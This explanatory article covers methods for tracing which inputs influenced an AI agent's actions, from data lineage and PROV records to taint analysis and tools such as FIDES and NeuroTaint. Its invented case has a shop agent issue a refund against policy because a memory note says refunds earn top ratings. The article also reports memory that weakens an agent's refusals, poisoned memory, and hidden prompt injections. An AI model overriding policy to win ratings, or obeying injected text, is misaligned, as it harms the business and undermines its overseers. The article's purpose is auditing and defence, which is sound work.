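# Tracking which inputs influenced an AI agent's actions: uses in accountability, debugging, harm attribution and oversight

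## An agent's inputs and what it means for one to influence an action

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Agents now cancel reservations, update customer records, write software and start payments. Before each action, the model takes in a large amount of text from many places, and only a little of it may come from the person who made the request. Tracking the inputs behind an action means recording that text and then working out which parts of it affected the action.

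A record of which inputs influenced an AI agent's actions might let an organisation answer for what its agent did, or let a developer find the cause of bad behaviour. It might also help to settle who should pay for a harm, and let people supervise more AI work than they have time to read. Recording the inputs and actions is mostly ordinary software engineering. Working out which inputs made a difference is harder, because a neural network turns the inputs into the action, and nobody can simply look at the numbers inside it and see how they combine to produce a given output.

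### How an agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness, the program around the model, first builds a list of text items: tool descriptions, standing instructions, notes about the computer the agent is running on, and the user's request. Each item has a role that ranks how much weight its content should carry, from system (the highest) through developer and user to assistant. The model processes the list and produces either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the list and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message and no tool request. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

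A model's context is all the text it receives at a given step. The trajectory is the ordered record of the run, with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls, results and outputs. Because Codex resends the full list each time, its operator could in principle keep a copy of every context, but in practice the record has gaps. Codex receives the model's reasoning as a short summary plus an encrypted block that a person reading the log cannot interpret. When the list grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter, partly encrypted version of the conversation so far. An instruction from the first minute of a run can therefore still influence an action hours later, after its wording has dropped out of the context.

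### Where the inputs come from

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) explains that the user's message is only a small part of what the model receives. Much of the rest consists of standing instructions from the company that trained the model, the business that built the product and the user, and these can conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described a "Chain of Command" that gives each instruction an authority level so that the model can work out which one should prevail. Conflicts arise even without ill will. In transcripts of its own staff's work, Anthropic found single requests that contained instructions both to leave suitable documentation and to add no comments.

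Other text arrives while the agent works, including documents from a search, the output of tools such as databases, and messages from other agents working on the same job. Memory adds notes from earlier sessions, which the harness puts into the context of later ones. Anthropic used to encourage users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to save such notes themselves, but the agent now saves them automatically. The agent's own earlier reasoning and replies also return to it as context. Any of these inputs may matter most. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) labelled the main driver of a behaviour in each of more than 1,300 trajectories, and their scheme had to allow for user and system instructions, memories, tool results and the agent's own responses.

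Training data influences every action an agent takes, but it doesn't appear in any log of the run. It acts through the model's weights, the numbers set during training. For example, a model may have learned in training that shops often refund late parcels, and this in-weight knowledge can make a refund likely before the agent has read anything about the case.

Weights and memory are easy to confuse, since an agent can learn from experience through either. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested them separately and found that notes saved in memory can change behaviour a great deal on their own. One coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after three rounds of saving lessons from its own work, with no change to its weights. An auditor can read and delete notes like these, but can't do the same with a lesson in the weights because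 it isn't stored as text.

### A refund nobody asked for

The following case is invented, but it borrows its outline from one in *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents with memory, includes a similar case, in which an agent remembers refunds for lost parcels and also refunds customers who signed for their parcels.

A customer of an online shop writes to ask where a parcel is, and gives the order number. The shop's agent has four things in its context:

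- the shop's policy, under which a customer can have a refund only when a parcel is more than 14 days late;
- the customer's message;
- a tracking result, which puts the parcel 9 days late;
- a memory note, which the agent saved after earlier conversations, to the effect that refunds earn top ratings.

The agent issues a full refund. Its call to the refund tool contains the order number and a reason, "9 days late". The customer is pleased, and the log shows no errors.

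Suppose an investigator reruns the case several times, leaving out one input each time. Without the memory note, the agent just reports the delay. Without the policy, it still issues the refund. Without the tracking result, it also issues the refund but leaves the reason blank. Without the customer's message, there is no request, so the agent does nothing.

| Input | In the context? | Content in the refund call? | Did the refund depend on it? | Good reason for the refund? | Who answers for its being there? |
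|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | No | No | No, it counts against | The shop |
| Customer's message | Yes | Order number | Yes | No, only a question about the parcel | The customer |
| Tracking result | Yes | "9 days late" | No | No, too early | The carrier |
| Memory note | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear |

### Five relations between an input and an action

Each column of the table after the first shows a different relation, and people easily confuse these relations when they talk about "influence". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents and sets out tests that distinguish most of them.

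An input was present if the harness supplied it to the model, and the log shows whether it did. A present input may still have no effect on the action. The policy was in the context throughout, but removing it does not change the refund. This matters to the shop because the policy was the one input that should have stopped the refund, and a record listing only the inputs that influenced the action would omit it.

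Content may also pass from an input into the action, verbatim or paraphrased, and comparing the two texts will often show this. The phrase "9 days late" in the refund call came from the tracking result. The delay only filled in a field on the form, and the agent issues the refund without it, but anyone who reads the call will think the delay was the reason.

An action depended on an input, in the counterfactual sense, if without that input the action would not have occurred or would have been less likely. Logs don't record this dependence unless the harness triggers the step automatically, so someone has to remove or alter the input and run the step again, or infer the answer in some other way. The refund depended on the memory note in this sense, although none of the note's words appear in the refund call. Wang and colleagues also distinguish whether a step happens from how it turns out.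 This distinction is useful for describing the tracking result, which affected the wording of the stated reason but not whether the refund was issued.

An input evidentially supports an action if it is a good reason for the action. A third party can judge this by reading the input and the conditions for the action, without running the agent. The agent need not have seen the input. For example, a warehouse report that the parcel had burned would be a good reason for a refund even if the agent never opened the database containing the report.

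Now suppose the parcel is 16 days late and the reruns give the same results as before. The policy and the tracking result together justify a refund, but the agent still issues it because of the note about ratings. The outcome is right, but the shop still has the same problem. Philosophers recognise this pattern in human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which a person acts. Its example is a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax may well reduce child obesity, but that is not why she introduces it. The entry also recognises reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated anyone. This is probably the safest way to describe the memory note, because a rerun can show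 that the note explains the refund without settling whether a language model has motives.

Whether an input supports an action is harder to judge when the input is false. Suppose a scanner fault makes a 9-day delay look like 16 days. Many philosophers hold that only facts can be normative reasons, and on that view nothing favours the refund. Wang and colleagues take the input's content as given, so on their test the tracking result does support the refund. Both verdicts are useful to an auditor, because the agent had adequate grounds on the evidence it received and the carrier needs to fix its scanner.

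Responsibility concerns people, but a trajectory records little about them. The agent wrote the memory note itself, but customers gave the ratings behind it, somebody at the shop turned on automatic memory, and a manager may have approved the launch. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a ledger that ties technical records to approvals and waivers, so that an organisation can reconstruct who authorised a change. A person can also be responsible for an input that has not influenced any action, such as an outdated policy that an employee leaves in the shop's files.

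### Security questions and audit questions

Many methods for tracing inputs come from computer security, where an attacker might hide instructions in a web page or an email. A security engineer needs to know whether untrusted text could have reached a sensitive action, preferably in time to block it. A false alarm is inconvenient, but a missed attack could compromise the customer database, so a method that flags possible influence too often can still be a good defence.

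The same answer is almost useless to an auditor, because all four inputs could have reached the refund. A check that treats customers' text as untrusted would flag the customer's message, which was not at fault. It would pass the memory note, because the shop's own agent wrote it, unless the check also traced the note back to the ratings behind it. There was also no attack to detect. The auditor, looking back at the action, wants to know which input actually led to it, how much that input mattered and whether it should have.

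Several inputs can influence one action, and which of them matters depends on what is being asked about it. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an airline agent that cancels a booking. The decision to cancel rests on the airline's policy and the passenger's confirmation, while the booking number comes from the passenger's request. Their benchmark therefore pairs each action with a question. Its 1,396 questions concern the policy behind an action, the origin of a value in it, the spread of an error or the source of unsafe behaviour. Chen and colleagues instead marked exactly one primary component per trajectory, partly because they expected annotators to agree less about a set of equal causes. A single label is easier to score, but in the airline example it would leave out inputs that an auditor might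 well need to know about.

An input's influence is a matter of degree, because a model usually picks its output by sampling from probabilities. If the shop's agent issued a refund in 90 of 100 reruns with the memory note and in 5 of 100 without it, the note would account for most of the refunds. If the figures were 90 and 80, deleting the note would only slightly reduce refunds.

Whether an input should have influenced an action depends on what that input was permitted to determine, which measuring the model cannot establish. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the rule for what is permitted from the application and applies it separately to each part of an action. In the refund case, the customer's message is allowed to determine which order is at issue, but not whether a refund is due.

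Liao and colleagues built 450 small tasks and added a piece of evidence to each, changing only its label from trusted to untrusted. When the evidence pointed away from the correct action, changing the label altered what the agent did in 5.4% of cases, so the models do take some account of sources. However, they do not completely ignore unauthorised ones. In 2.4% of comparisons in a second test, the agent acted correctly with all the evidence, acted incorrectly when the researchers removed one legitimate item, and acted correctly again when they also removed the unauthorised material. Checking only whether the original action was correct would have missed this weakness. These rates come from stress tests and do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

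The same study suggests that permission is not always obvious to people either. Three outside annotators with PhD-level training used a written guide to decide which inputs were valid grounds for which decisions. Their agreement was 0.67, where 1 is perfect.

### The argument for recording influence

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether an agent complied with the rules and to assign responsibility. Auditability is the system property that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence.

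That claim makes auditability necessary for accountability. The argument for tracking influence in particular is more ambitious. It is that a record of which inputs influenced an agent's actions would help organisations answer for those actions, developers debug misaligned behaviour, courts or insurers attribute harm, and supervisors oversee work they cannot check in full.

These uses require different relations. An organisation that has to answer for an action needs to establish presence and responsibility, and could do much of this with good logs and a list of approvals. A developer looking for a cause needs to establish dependence, as does a claimant who wants to show that a vendor's data led to a loss. The claimant must then also connect the data to a person or company. A supervisor with ten thousand actions to check and time for fifty needs a quicker method, such as one that flags actions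 based on inputs that do not justify them.

It therefore matters how well anyone can establish dependence and support, and Wang and colleagues' scheme gives reason for caution. A log can show directly that an input was present, but dependence on that input is nearly always inferred, and support is always either somebody's judgement or the agent's own assertion. If the inference is wrong, an investigation may blame the tracking result and leave the memory note in place for the next customer who asks about a parcel.

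## Data lineage: which records a result was built from

Database researchers studied a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. A query may search millions of records and return a single row, and a user may need to know which records that row came from. For a large class of queries, the user can work this out exactly from the query and the data, without running experiments. Work on tracing agents borrows much of its vocabulary from this field, but the same methods don't give exact answers for a language model.

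### One loan query

Suppose a lender keeps a table of applicants and a table of their incomes. Four records matter here:

- **a**: applicant 17, Dana Reed
- **i1**: applicant 17, salary, verified
- **i2**: applicant 17, rent from a flat, verified
- **i3**: applicant 17, freelance work, not verified

A query selects the number and name of every applicant with a verified income. The database first joins the two tables, pairing record a with each income record that has the same applicant number. It then drops the pair containing i3, which nobody has verified. Next, it keeps only the number and name from each remaining pair, a step called projection. This leaves two identical rows, which the database merges into one result row, (17, Dana Reed).

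*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes between which source data influenced the existence of a row like this and which locations its contents came from.

**Why-provenance** explains why a row appears in a query's result. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) defines it using witnesses, which are sets of records that are enough to produce the row. Formally, if the query Q returns the row t from the database I, a witness is any subset J of I for which Q(J) still contains t. Dana's row needs a and at least one of i1 and i2, while i3 makes no difference, so the row has six witnesses. Four of them contain unnecessary records.

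The number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database, so why-provenance keeps only a small collection of them, called the witness basis. The structure of the query determines which witnesses are in the basis. This query builds each row from one applicant record and one income record, so the basis consists of {a, i1} and {a, i2}. Every other witness contains at least one of these two sets.

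The two sets show what would happen if the lender deleted any combination of records. The row would survive the deletion of i1, because {a, i2} would be intact, but it would disappear if the lender deleted a, or both i1 and i2. An investigator who removed only one record at a time would conclude that neither income record mattered. An older definition of lineage pools the contributing records into one set, {a, i1, i2}, which doesn't show that either income record would have been enough.

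**Where-provenance** identifies the cells from which a query copied a value, where a cell is one column of one record. The query copied "Dana Reed" from the name cell of record a. Neither income record supplied any part of the name, although the row would not exist without at least one of them. Similarly, in the refund case, the phrase "9 days late" came from the tracking result, but the refund depended on the memory note.

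The applicant number appears in both tables, so its where-provenance depends on which table the programmer copied it from, even though the result is the same. Why-provenance can also change when a programmer rewrites a query without changing its results, but Cheney and colleagues show that the minimal witnesses, which contain no unnecessary records, stay the same. This makes them safer for an auditor who cares about what a query does rather than how it is written.

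**How-provenance** records the way in which the query combined the records. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, give each record a label and do algebra on the labels as the query runs. When the query joins two records, it multiplies their labels, so · means that it used both together. When it merges identical rows, it adds their labels, so + means that there was more than one way to reach the row. A filter multiplies by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails. For Dana's row, the calculation goes as follows:

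1. The join produces three pairs, with the labels a·i1, a·i2 and a·i3.
2. The filter turns a·i3 into 0 and leaves the other two unchanged.
3. The projection merges the two remaining pairs, giving **a·i1 + a·i2**.

The lender can then replace the labels with numbers. If every label is 1, the polynomial equals 2, the number of ways the query produced the row. If i1 turns out to be forged, setting it to 0 leaves 1, so the row still has support. The same expression works for probabilities, with · read as "and" and + as "or". Suppose the lender is certain of a, thinks i1 is 90% likely to be genuine and i2 50% likely, and treats the two as independent. The chance that at least one genuine income record supports the row is then 95%.

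Green and colleagues also show that a plain list of contributing records omits how the records were combined. In one of their examples, two result rows both draw on the records r and s, but their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If s is unreliable, the first row can still be derived from r alone, but every derivation of the second row uses s.

These definitions suit queries that filter, join, project and merge, but they work less well when a result depends on something being absent. Suppose the lender also excludes anyone on a list of defaulters. Dana's row now depends on Dana not being on that list, so the older definition of lineage includes the entire list. Lineage is therefore sometimes too broad to be of much use, even for databases. Explaining why an expected row is missing is a separate problem.

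### From queries to pipelines

A loan decision usually involves more than one query. The data may pass through an import from a credit agency, a cleaning script, a statistical model and a loan officer, and no single set of query rules covers all of these steps. Lineage for a data pipeline therefore often records which datasets each step read and what it produced, but not which input rows each output row came from.

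PROV is a standard format for such records, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a loan application. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. PROV's "agents" include banks and clerks as well as software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

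The relations between entities, activities and agents have past-tense names because they describe what has already happened. An activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, and an activity "was associated with" an agent. In an example from the research project PLEAD (Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions), the activity of assessing a credit application used application 42, was associated with a retail bank and took about 19 seconds.

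PROV only partly defines "was derived from", the relation closest to influence. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the painting, but few people would say that the painting derives from that paint. Derivation therefore requires more than use and generation, but the standard doesn't specify what else, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

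In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) used PROV records to explain loan decisions. They worked with the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and built a pipeline for an imaginary lender. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The pipeline automatically approves applications when that probability is no more than about 20% and rejects them when it is above 50%. A simulated loan officer decides the rest.

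In two workshops with ICO experts, the team collected questions people might ask about a decision, drafted example answers and worked out what the records would need to contain. They identified 13 categories of explanation. Eight address an applicant's concerns, such as whether a human took part, where the data came from and whether it was up to date. The other five address the lender's, such as who selected the data and how the company chose its thresholds. A prototype then generated written explanations from the records.

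This may be enough for many complaints about automated decisions. For example, the record can show whether the lender used an out-of-date credit report. But it can't show why the model returned 55% and not 45%, or which piece of data pushed the application over the threshold. It can show that the model did not receive the applicant's gender, but not how the model weighed the data it did receive. Huynh and colleagues note that the ICO's guidance cites their approach as a way to explain the processing of data before it reaches the "black box".

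The team later generalised the work beyond loans in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022). A harder practical problem is that pipelines often cross company boundaries. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) point out that people usually lose sight of data once it moves to another organisation, and propose recording the whole chain of inputs to a decision.

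### Records of agent runs

An agent run resembles a pipeline whose steps aren't fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent tracing, describe PROV-AGENT, which adapts PROV to agent runs by adding prompts, model responses, decisions and tool interactions.

Engineers use OpenTelemetry to follow a request as it passes through many connected programs. It records the request as a trace made of spans, each covering one timed operation, such as a database lookup. A trace of the refund run could show the tracking lookup, the model call and the refund call, and how long each took. This would help an engineer find out why the agent was slow, but it wouldn't show that the agent issued the refund because of a note about ratings.

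Wang and colleagues combine the two traditions in what they call an execution-provenance graph, which has two kinds of nodes. Evidence units, such as documents, memory notes or the text of tool requests, have content that someone can compare with other content. Execution units, such as tool calls, are events with an actor and a start and end time. A flat log often puts a tool call and its result in one entry, but the graph separates them because the call is an event and the result is text that later steps may rely on.

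Nine relations connect the nodes, in four families:

| Family | Relations | How an investigator establishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Use, Generate, Update | Mostly by reading the log |
| Content | Derive | By checking whether one text is a transformed version of another |
| Causal | Trigger, Depend-on | Usually by changing something and rerunning the step |
| Evidential | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | By judging what the texts say |

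Trigger records what influenced whether a step happens, and Depend-on records what influenced its outcome. Invalidate marks a record that should no longer be relied on, such as an old policy that a new one has replaced. The graph has no relation for one step following another, because timestamps already show the order and order alone does not establish influence.

The survey also found no benchmark that evaluates the complete chain of provenance in such a graph, although 26 of the 71 works it covers provide benchmarks or datasets. A benchmark for checking citations, for example, rarely includes the correct answers needed to test memory or tool use. Developers can therefore measure how well a system handles parts of the chain, but an auditor who receives a complete graph has no published error rate for it.

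Wang and colleagues built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, so a suitable benchmark may exist outside it. No second person independently checked their ratings. The field is also very new, with 24 of the 71 works dating from 2026.

### The refund as a graph

The diagram below shows the part of the refund case that the shop could draw from its logs. Capitals mark events and lower case marks texts. An arrow into an event means the event used the text, and an arrow out means the event generated it.

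```
shop's policy -----------------------+
customer's message ------------------+
TRACKING LOOKUP -> tracking result --+--> MODEL CALL -> refund request -> REFUND CALL
MEMORY SAVE -> memory note ----------+
```

The memory save happened in an earlier session, so the shop can draw that arrow only if it kept the earlier log and gave the note an identifier that appears in both sessions. Without that identifier, nobody could trace the note in the graph back to the customer ratings it was based on.

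All four inputs have the same relation to the model call, so the diagram gives no reason to suspect the note more than the policy. The relations that distinguish them have to come from elsewhere:

| Input | Relation | What it connects to | How the shop would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | Derive | Order number in the request | Comparing the texts |
| Customer's message | Trigger | Refund call | Rerunning without the message |
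| Tracking result | Derive | "9 days late" in the request | Comparing the texts |
| Tracking result | Depend-on | Stated reason for the refund | Rerunning without the result |
| Memory note | Trigger | Refund call | Rerunning without the note |
| Policy | Contradict | Refund request | Reading the 14-day rule |

No input has a Support relation to the refund. The important finding is that the memory note's row has a Trigger but no Support. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in an agent whose memory an attacker has poisoned.

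### Why a model call is different

Lineage is exact for the loan query because every operation follows a known rule. The database read i1, i2 and i3, so a log of its reads would list all three. Applying the rules shows that the filter removed i3, so i3 contributed nothing to Dana's row. Anyone with the query and the tables can repeat this check and get the same answer.

A model call has no such rules, only trained weights, and any part of the context may affect any word of the output that comes after it. The log can show only that the model used everything in the context. Wang and colleagues therefore treat Use as an overestimate of dependence on the texts in a run, because it includes the inputs that mattered along with many that did not.

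An auditor could try to apply the database definition anyway, treating the context as a small database and looking for the smallest sets of inputs that still lead to a refund. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, from 16 for four inputs to more than a billion for 30. The agent also samples its output, so the auditor would need to run each combination several times, and could only estimate the probability that it leads to a refund.

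Even with unlimited computing power, the result would be less informative for an agent than for a query. Adding records to the lender's tables can never remove Dana's row from the output of the original loan query. This property, called monotonicity, lets two small witness sets stand for all six. Language models lack it, so an agent that sees only the customer's message and the memory note might issue the refund, but refuse when it also sees a firmly worded policy. Even if a set of inputs is enough for an action on its own, the agent may act differently when its context also contains other inputs.

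The overestimate also grows during a run. A harness like Codex's resends the earlier text with each model call, so each call uses the results of the calls before it. After a few dozen steps, nearly everything the agent has read has a path to its latest action, and an accurate lineage record of that action may list the whole trajectory.

Lineage remains precise for the steps before and after the model. The tracking result came from an ordinary database lookup, so the carrier can trace "9 days late" to particular parcel scans and check the scanner. Lineage can also rule inputs out, because under PROV's definition an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it. If the logs are complete and unaltered, and they show no path from a customer's old complaint to the model call, then the complaint played no part in the refund, unless it had reached the model through training.

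For the inputs that remain, more detailed logging would not help much. Wang and colleagues recommend logging individual steps and spending the money instead on the ability to rerun a step with something changed, and on people who judge support according to agreed rules. If the shop recorded every token, it would have a more detailed list of what the model used, but the list would still include both the policy and the memory note.

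## Taint analysis: which inputs could have reached an action

Security engineers often have to track data through programs they can't fully inspect. Taint analysis does this by marking data where it enters a program and carrying the mark to everything the program computes from it. If a marked value reaches a sensitive operation, such as a payment, the engineer knows that the outside data could have affected it. The method doesn't require an explanation of why the program acted as it did, which makes it attractive for language models, but without one the marks have to spread to everything the data might have affected.

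### Labels and the join rule

Researchers call these marks labels. Dorothy Denning set out the standard way to combine them in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Her model orders labels from less to more restrictive. The simplest version has only two, with "trusted" below "untrusted". Two labels combine into their join, the lowest label at or above both. The ordered set is a lattice if each pair also has a highest label at or below both, but taint analysis mostly needs only the joins.

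Under the join rule, an output's label is the join of its inputs' labels, so the sum of a trusted number and an untrusted number is untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that labels can also be sets of people. If each label lists who may have written a text, the join is the union, because anyone who wrote either document could have contributed to a summary of both. If each label lists who may read a text, the join is the intersection, because only people allowed to read both documents should see the summary. An auditor would more likely use sets of sources. In the refund case, the tracking result would initially be labeled {tracking} and the memory note {note}, and anything computed from both would be labeled {tracking, note}.

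### Explicit and implicit flows

In an explicit flow, a program copies or transforms a value:

```
days = tracking["days_late"]
reason = str(days) + " days late"
```

In an implicit flow, a value affects what the program does, although none of its content passes into the output:

```
refund = False
if "top ratings" in note: refund = True
```

The code copies nothing from the note into `refund`, but a value of True shows that the note contains the phrase, and False shows that it doesn't. A tracker that records only the assignments that run would miss the False case.

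The shop's agent behaves as if it contained both pieces of code.

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, is the strictest standard for ruling out both kinds of flow. An input does not interfere with an output if no change to the input can change the output. The memory note would meet this standard if the shop could replace it with any other text and the agent would still make the same decision. Programmers can sometimes prove noninterference for a short program, but a language model will rarely satisfy it because almost any change to the context shifts the output probabilities a little.

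Practical trackers make two kinds of error. Over-tainting means marking so much that the marks no longer distinguish anything. The join rule tends towards this even in simple code. For example, `x = days * 0` always sets `x` to 0, but `x` still gets the label of the tracking result. Under-tainting means failing to mark something that the input affected. A tracker that follows only copied values would under-taint `refund` because it would miss the note.

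Over-tainting gets worse over time, as investigators have found with operating system audit logs. These logs record which program read or wrote which file, but not what the program did with the data. Suppose an email program reads 500 messages in a day and then saves one attachment. The log doesn't record which message the attachment came from, so an investigator must assume it could depend on all 500. If another program opens the attachment, everything that program writes afterwards has the same 500 possible sources. Security researchers call this dependency explosion. One remedy is to divide a long-running program's work into smaller units, such as one per email. A model call is harder to divide, because the model takes in the whole context at once.

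### The join rule in an agent

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a planner that uses labels to enforce security rules on agents. A planner is the part of the harness that decides what to send to the model and which tool calls to run.

They start with a basic planner that keeps one label for the whole conversation and joins it with the label of each new message. Nobody can tell which messages the model used, so its reply inherits the label of everything it received. Any tool call in the reply inherits that label too, and so does the tool's result. In the refund case, the labels would build up like this:

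| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| The harness loads the policy | {policy} |
| The harness adds the memory note | {policy, note} |
| The customer's message arrives | {policy, note, message} |
| The model requests a tracking lookup | {policy, note, message} |
| The tracking result comes back | {policy, note, message, tracking} |
| The model requests a refund | {policy, note, message, tracking} |

Every part of the refund request, including the order number and the stated reason, now has all four labels. Even the tracking result has the note's label, because the model had read the note before it requested the lookup. The labels correctly list the possible influences, but the auditor could have taken the same list from the log. Using only "trusted" and "untrusted" would be even less informative, because a single untrusted input would make the refund untrusted without showing which input it was.

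FIDES reduces the problem by limiting what the model reads. When a tool result would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. If the shop's agent had handled the tracking result this way, it could have filled in the reason for the refund without reading about the delay. The auditor would know that the delay did not influence the decision.

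Often, though, the agent needs some of the hidden information, such as whether the parcel is more than 14 days late. FIDES can send that question to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only yes or no, so at most one bit of information from the tracking result reaches the decision.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with attacks hidden in the data. With suitable rules, it stopped every attack. It also completed 16% more tasks than the basic planner under enforced rules, when both used OpenAI's o1 model. Hiding data this way gives an auditor exact answers about data the model never saw. But the shop has to set it up before the agent runs, and it can't separate inputs the model has already read together.

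*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes label propagation through language models as an open problem. It argues that, for now, the only safe assumption is that an output carries the labels of all its inputs. To improve on this, it suggests, among other things, measuring how much information passes from each input to the output, and changing inputs to see how the agent's actions change. Three recent systems try versions of these ideas.

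### Dropping labels that make little difference

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, keep a label only if removing the inputs that carry it makes the model's output noticeably less likely. They divide the model's input into a prompt, which always stays, and a set of labelled documents. For any candidate label, they keep only the documents at or below it in the lattice and check how well the model still predicts its original output. The candidate passes if

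**U(all documents) − U(remaining documents) ≤ λ**

where λ is a tolerance that the user chooses. U is a measure of utility, for which they use minus the perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable an output is under the model. For an output of one token it is simply 1 divided by the token's probability, so an output the model was certain to produce has a perplexity of 1.

The algorithm starts with the label of the full context and tests the slightly more permissive labels just below it. If a label passes, the algorithm tests the labels below that one. If a label fails, the algorithm skips everything below it. At the end, it returns the most permissive labels it reached.

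Suppose the shop treats the customer's message as the prompt and gives each of the other three inputs its own label. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the output is a single token meaning "refund". With invented probabilities, the test might go like this:

| Documents kept | Chance of a refund | Perplexity | Loss of utility | Passes at λ = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 90% | 1.11 | – | – |
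| Tracking result, note | 95% | 1.05 | −0.06 | Yes |
| Policy, note | 88% | 1.14 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Policy, tracking result | 5% | 20 | 18.9 | No |
| Note only | 93% | 1.08 | −0.04 | Yes |
| None | 8% | 12.5 | 11.4 | No |

The algorithm can drop the policy and the tracking result but not the note, so it returns {note}, which is what the auditor needed to know. If the shop scored the entire refund call instead, the output would probably include the tracking result too, because the model could hardly predict "9 days late" without it.

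The algorithm is guaranteed to find every minimal label only if utility is monotonic, meaning adding documents never makes the output harder to predict. The refund case breaks this assumption, because adding the policy lowers the chance of a refund from 95% to 90%. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that real models don't always satisfy the assumption and treat their algorithm as a heuristic.

The same feature causes a bigger problem for an audit. Removing an input that weighs against an action makes the action more likely, so the input qualifies for removal even if it strongly affected the model. The result {note} would not show the auditor that the agent had read the policy and acted against it.

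Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 models. In one test, each question came with 14 separately labeled documents, giving 16,384 possible combinations of labels. The method found exactly the right combination for 86% of questions. Another test used pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles. For 647 of 3,465 questions, the reliable article alone was enough, so the answer should have received a better label than the join rule would give it. The smaller of two models found the better label for 57% of these questions. In about 23% of the instances where it assigned a better label, it had dropped a label that the answer needed.

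In a third test, 20 short agent conversations included an unreliable search result that the answer didn't need. The method correctly improved the label in at least 17 of them. In all three tests, the right answers were based on which documents contained the necessary information. The tests are therefore a more direct measure of which documents support an answer than of which ones the model depended on, and a model can depend on a document it didn't need.

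Dropping a needed label does little harm to security, because the system discards the original output and runs the model again with only the remaining documents. The new output can't depend on anything the model didn't see. An auditor doesn't have this protection, because the shop has already paid the refund and generating a new decision doesn't change what influenced the old one.

### Following meaning, choices and memory

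*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that audits runs after they finish. The user lists sources, which are tools that bring in outside data, and sinks, which are tools whose actions have consequences. NeuroTaint looks for routes from the sources to the sinks. When an agent saves a note to memory, NeuroTaint saves its labels alongside the note and restores them when a later session reads it. In the refund case, the auditor could use these labels to trace the note back to the customer ratings behind it.

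At each sink, NeuroTaint checks whether content from a source appears in the tool request:

1. It looks for a unique code that it added to the source text.
2. It looks for shared strings of characters.
3. It compares the meanings of the two texts, using numerical representations called embeddings.
4. It splits long sources into chunks and compares each chunk separately.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint checks for an implicit flow. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. It doesn't rerun the agent to test this prediction. The language model also estimates its own confidence, and Cai and colleagues did not calibrate those estimates.

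The order of these checks could mislead the shop. Suppose the shop lists both the tracking lookup and the agent's memory as sources. NeuroTaint would find "9 days late" in both the tracking result and the refund call. It runs the counterfactual check only when the content checks find nothing, so it would report the tracking result and never test the memory note.

Cai and colleagues evaluated NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, outside content was supposed to reach or influence a sink. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real flows found). NeuroTaint scored 0.928, and their FIDES baseline scored 0.522. NeuroTaint also found 37 of the 40 implicit flows, in which outside content influences a sink without passing into it.

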